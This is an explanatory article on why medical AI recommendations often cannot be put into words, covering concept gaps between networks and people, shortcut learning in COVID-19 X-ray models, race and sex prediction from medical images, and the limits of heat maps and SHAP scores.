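# AI recommendations that cannot be explained in words: what doctors and scientists can rely on instead

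## What does it mean that an AI's internal model has no translation into words?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can reach a correct diagnosis, prediction or discovery through a calculation that matches no concept a physician or scientist has. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it will stop as systems improve. Physicians already receive recommendations that nobody can fully explain.

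EchoNext, for example, is an AI model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG) to estimate whether a patient has structural heart disease, a group of conditions that includes faulty valves and weak heart muscle. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and widely available, but it doesn't show the valves or the chamber walls, so cardiologists order an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan, to see them. Suppose a physician runs EchoNext on the ECG of a patient without symptoms. The model recommends an echocardiogram, which reveals a badly narrowed valve. The physician goes back to the ECG, finds nothing unusual, and asks why the model picked out this patient.

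The program's developers trained it on more than one million ECGs paired with echocardiograms, from over 230,000 patients, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. On their own data it reached an AUROC of about 0.85, meaning it scored a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it about 85 times in 100. Cardiologists know some signs of valve disease on an ECG, such as those of an enlarged left atrium or a delay in conduction. The review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* says neural networks also use patterns that are "imperceptible to human readers". Such a pattern may be too faint for the eye but have a familiar name once somebody points it out, or it may have no name at all.

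### How a network gets from an input to an answer

EchoNext is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. The ECG enters as a long list of voltage measurements. The first layer multiplies these measurements by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products in many combinations, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. This produces a new list of numbers, which the next layer processes in the same way. The last layer turns the list it receives into a risk score. An activation is the list of numbers at one point in the network for one input.

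A program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. During training, it repeatedly compares the network's scores with the echocardiogram results and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how networks work. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, gives the example of a neuron, number 456, that holds the value 0.42. Older AI programs worked on symbols such as "red" or "dog", so each step referred to something. In a network, each value mixes many earlier values, so the 0.42 means nothing to a reader.

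Networks contain regularities that people can find, which researchers call concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and carries no irrelevant information. The concept of a beak, for example, helps people pick out birds. A single neuron seldom represents a whole concept, so researchers mostly look for a direction, which is a fixed pattern spread across the whole activation. To test for the concept, they multiply the activation by the pattern, number by number, and add up the products. A high total means that the concept is present. A concept in this sense doesn't need a word. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, but English speakers can tell the colours apart without them.

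A physician who wants a reason could instead use an interpretable model, which is one whose calculation a person can follow. An example is a checklist that gives one point for high blood pressure and two for a heart murmur, where the calculation itself explains the result. For a network like EchoNext, the usual substitute is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the network has given its output. LIME, one of the best-known of these procedures, estimates which words of a text or parts of an image most influenced a particular output.

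A post-hoc explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. Demichelis recalls an image classifier that learned to identify wolves by snow, because its training photographs showed wolves only in snow. Suppose it labels a husky in a snowy yard as a wolf, and an explanation program cites the pointed ears and long muzzle. That explanation is plausible, because readers will accept it, but it is not faithful, because the ears and muzzle did not produce the answer. "There is snow in the picture" would be faithful, and would give the reader good reason to distrust the classifier. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. LIME's developers wrote, in a passage Demichelis quotes, that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model.

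### Three obstacles to a translation

The network may rely on a concept that no person has. For example, a direction in EchoNext's activations might rise when a slight delay in one part of the heartbeat coincides with a change of slope in another, but only at certain heart rates. If patients with this combination tend to have narrowed valves, training will favour it. Cardiology would have no name for the combination because no cardiologist had a reason to group those patients together. A long description might still exist, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) concede in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, but they reply that nobody could think or talk efficiently about houses if "house" took a paragraph each time. "No human counterpart" can therefore mean that only a short, usable concept is missing or, more strongly, that no description would do.

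Familiar concepts do not guarantee an explanation either, because there may be too many of them. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, a scale on which 0 means an even chance and larger numbers mean a more likely diagnosis. If a patient's score of 2.0, a probability of about 88%, is the sum of 1,000 contributions of 0.002 each, an explanation that names any ten of them accounts for 1% of the score. Removing those ten lowers the probability from 88.1% to 87.9%. Real networks are even harder to explain because their parts interact, and 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs. Grouping the contributions can make a short explanation possible. If 700 of them reflect a thickened left ventricle, one phrase covers 70% of the score. This does not work when the contributions do not form groups that a person would recognise.

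There may also be a translation that nobody can check. Demichelis compares engineers to the linguist in a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The linguist visits a people whose language no outsider knows, and a speaker points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could refer to the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or a rabbit in that particular position. Now suppose a researcher finds a direction in EchoNext along which activation is high for most patients with an enlarged left atrium, and labels it "enlarged left atrium". Old age or the make of ECG machine in one hospital's cardiac ward might fit the same recordings nearly as well. More recordings can rule out some rival labels. The researcher can also change the activation along that direction and see how the score changes, but this shows only how the direction affects the score, not which of several entangled properties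 it represents. If a program writes the labels, there is a further risk that it produces the words people expect.

If a company keeps its code or training data secret, a court or regulator can order it to disclose them, but disclosure would not solve this problem. The physician would have every weight in EchoNext and every step of the arithmetic, and would still have no explanation in words. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers already have the exact calculation of many networks and do not count this as understanding them. They compare this to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped its entire nervous system but have not learned from the map alone how the worm works.

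### Human and machine concept spaces

The best-known illustration of the missing-concept obstacle comes from a keynote by Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). She drew two overlapping regions, one for what humans can represent and one for what machines can represent. Her example from the machine-only part was move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

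Schut and colleagues, including Kim, use H for the set of human concepts, M for the set of machine concepts, and M − H for those only the machine has. They argue that most interpretability research has tried to fit all of M into the overlap between the two sets. Hewitt and colleagues add that even the overlap is suspect. When researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they named it the "sentiment neuron", but the machine's concept of sentiment probably differs from the human one in systematic ways that the familiar name hides. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts.

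Move 37 is weaker evidence for M − H, the knowledge that only machines have, than its fame suggests. Schut and colleagues list three sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A surprising move could come from any of these, and AlphaGo searched through a very large number of continuations. For more direct evidence, they took positions from human games and from games by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and ran both sets through AlphaZero's network. The activations from AlphaZero's games covered directions that those from the human games did not. This still falls short of proof, since a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in human play. A concept also stops being machine-only if people learn it.

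### Xeno-interpretability

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that a language model may contain "xeno-representations", internal distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. The paper separates identifying a representation from interpreting it, which researchers tend to conflate. Identifying a representation means locating it, measuring when it is active, and showing that changing it changes the output, while interpreting it means stating what it stands for. A research team could fully identify a representation and still fail to interpret it, a situation the paper calls "different from ordinary opacity".

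They set three tests for a candidate. It must recur reliably across a defined set of inputs. Intervening on it must change the model's behaviour more than an equally large random change does. Descriptions of it must be weak or unstable even though the structure itself is stable. One of their illustrations is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music, a legal exception that changes how a rule reads, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. The phrase "an expectation is overturned" roughly covers these cases, but the model's own grouping might be tighter.

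Pierucci and colleagues argue formally by counting distinctions, which are ways of splitting a network's possible states into two groups. N states allow 2 to the power N distinctions. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and therefore about 10 to the power 308 possible distinctions, far more than people could describe. If there are infinitely many states, some distinctions have no finite description. The count is correct, but it proves little because nearly all of these splits are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that a distinction counts as a representation only if the trained model reliably uses it. The same count applies to the states of the weather, but that is no reason to think the weather works with untranslatable concepts.

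The paper's better argument is that most interpretability methods start from a concept a researcher has already named and look for a match, so they would miss an unfamiliar concept even if it were common. This could explain why research keeps finding familiar things inside models, such as sentiment, refusal or place. Whether models contain unfamiliar concepts remains open. The paper's catalogue of xeno-representations is hypothetical, and its third test has a built-in weakness. If researchers can't label a stable structure, it could be a concept nobody has, but they could also have poor tools or have overlooked an ordinary concept that fits.

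### Does the gap close as models grow?

Some researchers expect the set of concepts that only machines have to shrink without deliberate effort. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier argued for "natural abstractions", summaries that any efficient learner would arrive at because of how the world is structured. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure capture most of what matters about it from a distance. People and machines learn from the same world, so if these ideas hold, a capable network should end up with concepts that people already have or could readily learn.

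Hewitt and colleagues reject this. They grant that the overlap seemed to grow as models approached human level, progressing from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poetry and code. But they point out that adding one meaningless word to some inputs drastically changes a model's response, for reasons no person can follow, and they expect such cases to persist. They argue that the gap will widen once models surpass human level, because the models will do things that people, by definition, do not yet know how to do.

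That last step moves too quickly from ability to concepts. A pocket calculator outdoes everyone at long division with no concept that a schoolchild lacks. Pierucci and colleagues recount how an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture connected with Erdős's unit-distance problem in 2026, after which mathematicians checked and analysed the argument. The result lay beyond what people had achieved, and it arrived in ordinary mathematical language. (How the model's activations arrived at it is another matter.)

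The convergence view is right only if networks grow alike and people can understand what the networks come to have in common. Pierucci and colleagues stress that two models could converge on a distinction that humans don't share.

Whether networks grow alike depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours inside a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours inside a language model, then counted how many appeared on both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with far larger collections. The overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 pairs, or a little over one neighbour in ten, and fell to 0.008 with 15 million. Two models can share neighbours in a small collection merely because it contains nothing closer. When the collection is large, the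 nearest neighbour in the vision model is, for example, a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the detail differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a separate flaw. Some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by comparing the real score with scores from shuffled pairs. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, then showed that the correction can itself erase a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85.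 They also attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the larger collection, which makes the comparison finer, and they regard overall convergence as an open question.

Other papers from 2026 give mixed evidence on convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and so expect it to persist at any scale. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) links the match between language and vision models to tests of factual knowledge but finds no significant link to mathematical problem-solving.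 If that holds up, convergence is weakest in abstract reasoning, where a scientist might most want a translation.

Comparisons with people are more relevant to the physician's problem. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five language models rate 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. They then used the ratings to predict how closely the brain activity of 22 listeners followed that of a storyteller. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, with the widest gaps for animacy, emotion and social content. But the models gave their ratings as answers to questions, so the study compares what they put into words. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) suggests that this matters, because larger models gave more human answers about which words are similar, but their internal representations did not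 follow the same trend.

The most direct test is to ask people to interpret a model's concepts. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, studied six vision models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They analysed responses from 377 people, who saw example images that strongly activated a feature and were asked either to click where it would respond in a new image or to describe it in words. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, an older model trained on human-labelled images scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80, and people also agreed less when describing their features. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

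Colin and colleagues offer one explanation of the result, "superhuman" features that serve the task well but make little sense to a human observer. Their data also fit a more ordinary explanation, which is that the newer models' features tended to spread over whole scenes, while features that responded to small, well-defined parts of an image were easier to understand. All six models scored well above chance, so none was completely unintelligible to people. Accuracy on standard vision tasks did not predict how understandable a model's features were, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate link. DINOv3, whose training explicitly rewards local features, scored 79.6 against 71 for its predecessor, DINOv2, which suggests that the training objective can substantially change how understandable features are, even between closely related models.

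## Can a model be right for reasons that doctors cannot see?

It can. The best-known early case involves retinal photographs, which show the back of the eye, including the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (a small pit that provides sharp central vision). Ophthalmologists look at these photographs every day and cannot tell from them whether the patient is a man or a woman, but Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks that could in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017).

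### Sex from a retinal photograph

The team, mostly at Google, wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from photographs of the eye. They used images from 284,335 patients, most from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large British research project. The networks predicted age, sex, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors from the image alone. For sex, the AUROC was 0.97 in both groups of new patients, 12,026 from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. The average error for age in the UK Biobank group was 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time. Smoking was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.71.

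Both groups of test patients came from the same two sources as the training patients, so these scores don't show how well the networks would work elsewhere. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports a better test, in which a model trained on 84,743 UK Biobank photographs was tried on 252 from a specialist eye centre. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Almost all of the loss was in eyes with a diseased fovea, where accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 85.4% in healthy eyes. The signal was therefore still present in photographs from another clinic, and some of it probably lies near the fovea. If the model had relied on a quirk of the camera, there would be no obvious reason for a diseased fovea to lower its accuracy.

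### Race from X-rays and scans

Radiologists had long assumed that nobody could identify a patient's race from an X-ray. They do no better than chance, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that standard networks do it easily. The team used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and was 0.81 on mammograms. In the study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the team trained a network on one collection of chest X-rays and tested it on another, and the AUROC for Black patients stayed between 0.96 and 0.98.

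Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the result. If the networks were relying on body weight, for example, weight alone should predict race fairly well, but body-mass index gave an AUROC of only 0.55. The patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65, while the images gave more than 0.95. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the networks still scored between 0.91 and 0.95. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team capped the brightness of the images to remove information about bone density, but the AUROC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one of the collections. Restricting the data to one hospital or one type of equipment also made little difference.

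The team altered the images in several ways but could not identify which feature was responsible for the performance. It remained high when they filtered out everything except fine texture, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. When they divided each X-ray into nine squares, erasing any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single square from the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88, but training on only the bottom middle square gave 0.60. Blurring did more harm, lowering the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

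Later work points to how hospitals take the X-rays. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) states its finding in its title, and *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) lists the view (whether the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back or back to front) among the major contributors. This is compatible with the tests on a single machine, since one machine can take both views. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a program that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the difference in words. It also attributes race prediction to how the images were taken, not to anatomy. This is modest evidence, because the program's first answer was correct for only 47% of the pairs in its own benchmark, and it would miss any difference that cannot be described in words.

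*An investigation into the causes of race bias* describes a comparable case from 2025 and comes closer to locating the signal. It reports that networks could predict race from a single MRI image of the heart with very high accuracy. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, but fell when they cropped the images tightly around the heart. Most of the signal was therefore outside the heart, in places such as the fat under the skin and in image artefacts.

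A network trained to find disease can hold information about a patient's race in its activations without using it for diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze its weights and trained only a new last layer to predict race. It reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients. They warned that if such a network misclassified all Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the images. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites a comparison in which race was about as detectable in the activations of single-disease networks as in those of a network trained on everyday photographs, so training on disease had added little, if any, information about race.

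### Putting the retinal signal into words

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues studied which features a network uses to tell male eyes from female ones. They trained their own network on a few thousand photographs, using only healthy eyes so that it could not rely on diseases more common in one sex. They then examined heat maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, and photographs that a program had altered until the network rated them more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

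Delavari and colleagues used these pictures as a source of hypotheses rather than as an explanation. They came up with 14 that they could measure, such as "the optic disc is larger in men". They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, then chose nine to test on another 400, and five held up. Male eyes had a greater total length of blood vessels, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

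The differences are small. Male eyes had 351 branches on average and female eyes 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in each group. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random male eye has more branches than a random female eye only about 58% of the time. In the first 100 photographs, the differences in the four vessel measurements had looked three to four times as large, so the second test was needed. The size of the optic disc had seemed one of the clearer differences, but it failed the second test.

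Next they tested whether people could use the five features. Twenty-six ophthalmologists saw pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and had to pick the male eye. They got 51.6% right, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training they got 65.9% right. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did equally well, rising from 52.0% to 66.2%.

AUROC also counts correctly ranked pairs, so these results can be compared with those of the networks. Delavari's network scored 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. Because the trained ophthalmologists also scored about 0.66, Delavari and colleagues suggested that people may have learned everything that could be learned from the network. But two observers can reach the same score in different ways, and the team did not test whether changing the five features in a photograph changed the network's answer. The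 facts they established about eyes therefore may or may not be the ones their network used.

Poplin's networks scored 0.97, and most of the gap between 0.66 and 0.97 remains unexplained. Delavari and colleagues mention an earlier study that compared about 40 measurements of the retina and reached 77.9% accuracy by combining those that differed, but it didn't correct for the false positives that come from testing so many. The rest of the gap could come from one strong feature that everybody has overlooked. It could also come from hundreds of differences as slight as the one in the number of branches, in which case there may never be a short description.

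The same group has since studied a more clinically useful question, whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. VCHRI's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026) describes how they trained a network to tell the sexes apart in patients with the disease. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar to keep the network from using those differences.

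### The COVID-19 models that read the wrong thing

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to the condition being diagnosed. In 2020, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical one to find out how it worked.

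Following the published models, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from journal figures and websites, and more than 112,000 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any difference between the two sources to tell the COVID-19 patients from the others. The networks did very well on X-rays held back from the same collection, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative images came from the same region, and those did poorly on the first collection too. Performance also dropped on outside data when they used simpler networks. It dropped even when the only positive cases tested were ones in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely that the Spanish cases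 were just harder to see.

DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find the shortcuts. X-rays carry a small marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the two sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image (an increase of 13.85 in log-odds) and fell almost 300-fold for the positive one (a decrease of 5.63). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another test, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the positive X-rays, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

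The networks may also have learned some real signs of COVID-19. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate program to make healthy X-rays resemble COVID-19 cases, it clouded the lungs, as the disease does, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the image. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from detecting signs of the disease. That inference is reasonable, given the drop in performance at other hospitals and the shortcuts they identified, but they did not measure the share directly.

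*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 and that adding more data does not necessarily remove them. Better data may help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a test for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. The test found them in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images in DeGrave's Spanish data. The negative images came from a different collection, and networks trained on the combination still failed on X-rays from elsewhere. A sound collection can therefore become misleading when researchers combine it with another, and the test can't detect shortcuts other than differences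 in sharpness and contrast.

### Telling a true signal from a shortcut

When its developers finished it, the COVID-19 network would have looked much like the retinal one. Both took an image and returned a score, and both did very well on images their developers had held back from training. A doctor who saw nothing in the image to justify the score would have learned little, because this happens both when a network detects a faint true signal and when it relies on a shortcut.

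The internal test also can't show whether a network detects disease or only reads the markers on the X-rays. Suppose a test set has 500 X-rays from a COVID-19 ward, all with one style of marker, and 500 from an ordinary clinic with another style. A network that reads only the marker gets all 1,000 right. At a hospital where every X-ray has the same marker, it gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

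**External data** would expose that network immediately. A good result at other hospitals rules out shortcuts that exist only where the training data came from, but some shortcuts also work elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network could use sex to score above chance at both without detecting the disease. In the race studies, networks still scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from other hospitals, depending on the hospital and the racial group, yet later work traced much of the signal to how staff took the images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart remained accurate at another institution, but predictions of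 race did not. The researchers concluded that the race predictions relied on other characteristics that differ between the groups.

A drop in performance at a new hospital does not prove that a model used a shortcut, either. The retinal model performed worse when disease had damaged the fovea, as one would expect if it relied on real anatomy.

**Controlled changes to the input** give more direct evidence about what a model uses. If swapping a marker changes the score far more than swapping random patches does, the model depends on the marker, at least in those images. But researchers can only test a specific feature this way if they have thought of it first. Otherwise, they can erase whole regions, as in the heart MRI study, and find roughly where the signal is without learning what it is.

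*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses a generative model to produce a version of an X-ray as if the patient had reported a different race, to see whether a diagnosis changes. This assumes that race varies independently of everything else that shapes the image, including anatomy and imaging conditions. If hospitals take X-rays of different groups in different ways, the assumption fails, and the model may change the view or the exposure along with race.

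Researchers can also control the data instead of the image. Matching patients, as in the study of diabetic eye disease, removes the differences that somebody has measured. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, as Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports. If the proportions are similar everywhere, identifying the hospital no longer helps a network predict the diagnosis, even if the network identifies it from features that nobody has noticed. Balancing the cases this way does not remove differences within a hospital, such as a separate X-ray machine in the ward for the sickest patients.

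Prospective testing means trying the model on patients as they arrive. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, Anna Goldenberg, who was developing a model to predict cardiac arrest, describes running it on live data without showing doctors its output, then comparing its predictions with what happens to the patients. A model that owes its accuracy to the way researchers assembled old records, for example by using images cropped from journals, should fail this test because new patients' data isn't assembled that way. But if the hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, and those images look different, a model that recognises bedside X-rays will predict illness in new patients too, until the hospital changes its routine.

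A biological mechanism gives some reason to expect a signal to last. Cardiologists know that men's and women's hearts differ in structure, so it is not very surprising that a network can recognise sex from an ultrasound video anywhere. But the existence of a mechanism does not show that a particular model uses it. COVID-19 does cloud the lungs, so clouding would have been a plausible explanation for the COVID-19 network's answers, but the network mostly relied on other signals.

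Mechanisms can also be wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes how doctors, on sound physiological reasoning, gave heart attack patients drugs against irregular heart rhythms, and the drugs increased deaths from irregular rhythms. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible in cancer patients because in theory this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed otherwise. The lack of a known mechanism is also weak evidence against a signal. When Poplin and colleagues published their results, ophthalmologists knew of no way to tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, even though the photographs did contain a difference.

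## What do heat maps and importance scores explain?

Attribution methods produce both heat maps of images and importance scores for the entries in a patient's record, such as age or blood pressure. These post-hoc methods give each part of the input a number for its share in the result. They are among the most common explanations of medical AI, but they explain less than most readers assume.

### How a heat map is made

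Occlusion is the easiest method to follow. A program covers a small square of an X-ray, runs the network again and records how much the score changes. It repeats this across the whole image, moving the square by a fixed step each time. The map colours each area by the size of the change. For an image 224 pixels wide and high, a 16-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time needs 27 × 27 = 729 runs. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, which applies the method to a lung cancer model, lists the amount of computation among its main drawbacks. The method was practical in that study because there were only 20 images.

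Occlusion can also miss information that occurs in several places. When Gichoya and colleagues erased any one of nine squares from their X-rays, networks still recognised race almost as well. An occlusion map with squares of that size would probably have been nearly blank.

Gradient maps take much less computation. The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone becomes slightly brighter. If adding 0.01 to the brightness raises the score by 0.02, the gradient is 2. A network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps, so a program can work backwards from the score, multiplying the effects of successive steps, to get the gradient at every pixel in a single pass.

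A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a network is already almost certain of pneumonia, changing any single pixel slightly may make no difference, so the map can be blank over the area that produced the answer. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a blank image, fading in the real one, and adding up the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its real and blank values. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM, which is popular in radiology, takes gradients at a late layer, where each number summarises a whole patch of the image, so its maps show smooth blobs.

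### How SHAP divides up a risk

SHAP is the best-known attribution method for patient records. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the patient's findings, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's risk and a baseline. The share of finding i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

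In this formula, n is the number of findings, and the sum runs over every set S of findings that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the findings in S have the patient's values and the rest take values from other patients. The second bracket is the rise in risk from adding finding i to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders of the findings in which exactly those in S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average rise from adding i, taken over all these orders.

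Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, and a patient with findings A and B has a risk of 70%. In model 1, either finding alone leaves the risk at 10%. Adding A first raises the risk by 0 points and adding it after B raises the risk by 60, so A's share is the average, 30 points. In model 2, either finding alone raises the risk to 40%, so A adds 30 points in either order and its share is 30. In model 3, either finding alone raises the risk to 70%, so A adds 60 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes after B, and its share is still 30. B's share is also 30 points in all three models.

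| | A alone | B alone | A and B | Share of A | Share of B | Risk after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 10% | 70% | 30 | 30 | 10% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 40% | 70% | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Model 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30 | 30 | 70% |

The scores are correct for all three models, since 10 + 30 + 30 = 70. But a doctor who wants to know how the output would change without finding A cannot learn it from them. (Whether treating A would change the patient's actual risk is a further question, about causes in the body and not about the model.)

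With two findings, a program could print the risk for all four combinations. Thirty findings have more than a billion combinations, so SHAP programs usually work from a sample of them.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

A heat map that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing networks' learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and making a new map at each stage. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same throughout. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

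With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of the model's layers had been randomized, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The outline remains because the method multiplies by the pixel values, so the map partly reproduces the image itself.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks can only memorise their training images and do no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had mattered.

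*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. The task matters because, in a picture of a single object, outlining the object is nearly the same as finding the relevant part of the image. A method that fails the original test may therefore still work on other tasks. Passing the test also proves little, since nobody has a correct map for a real network to compare the results with.

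### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

In medicine, a radiologist's markings are the obvious substitute for a correct heat map. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten conditions that are common on chest X-rays. The heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the abnormalities, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The team used three network designs and trained 30 networks for each combination of design and method, as AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports, so one badly trained network is unlikely to explain the result. Grad-CAM did best, but *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark.

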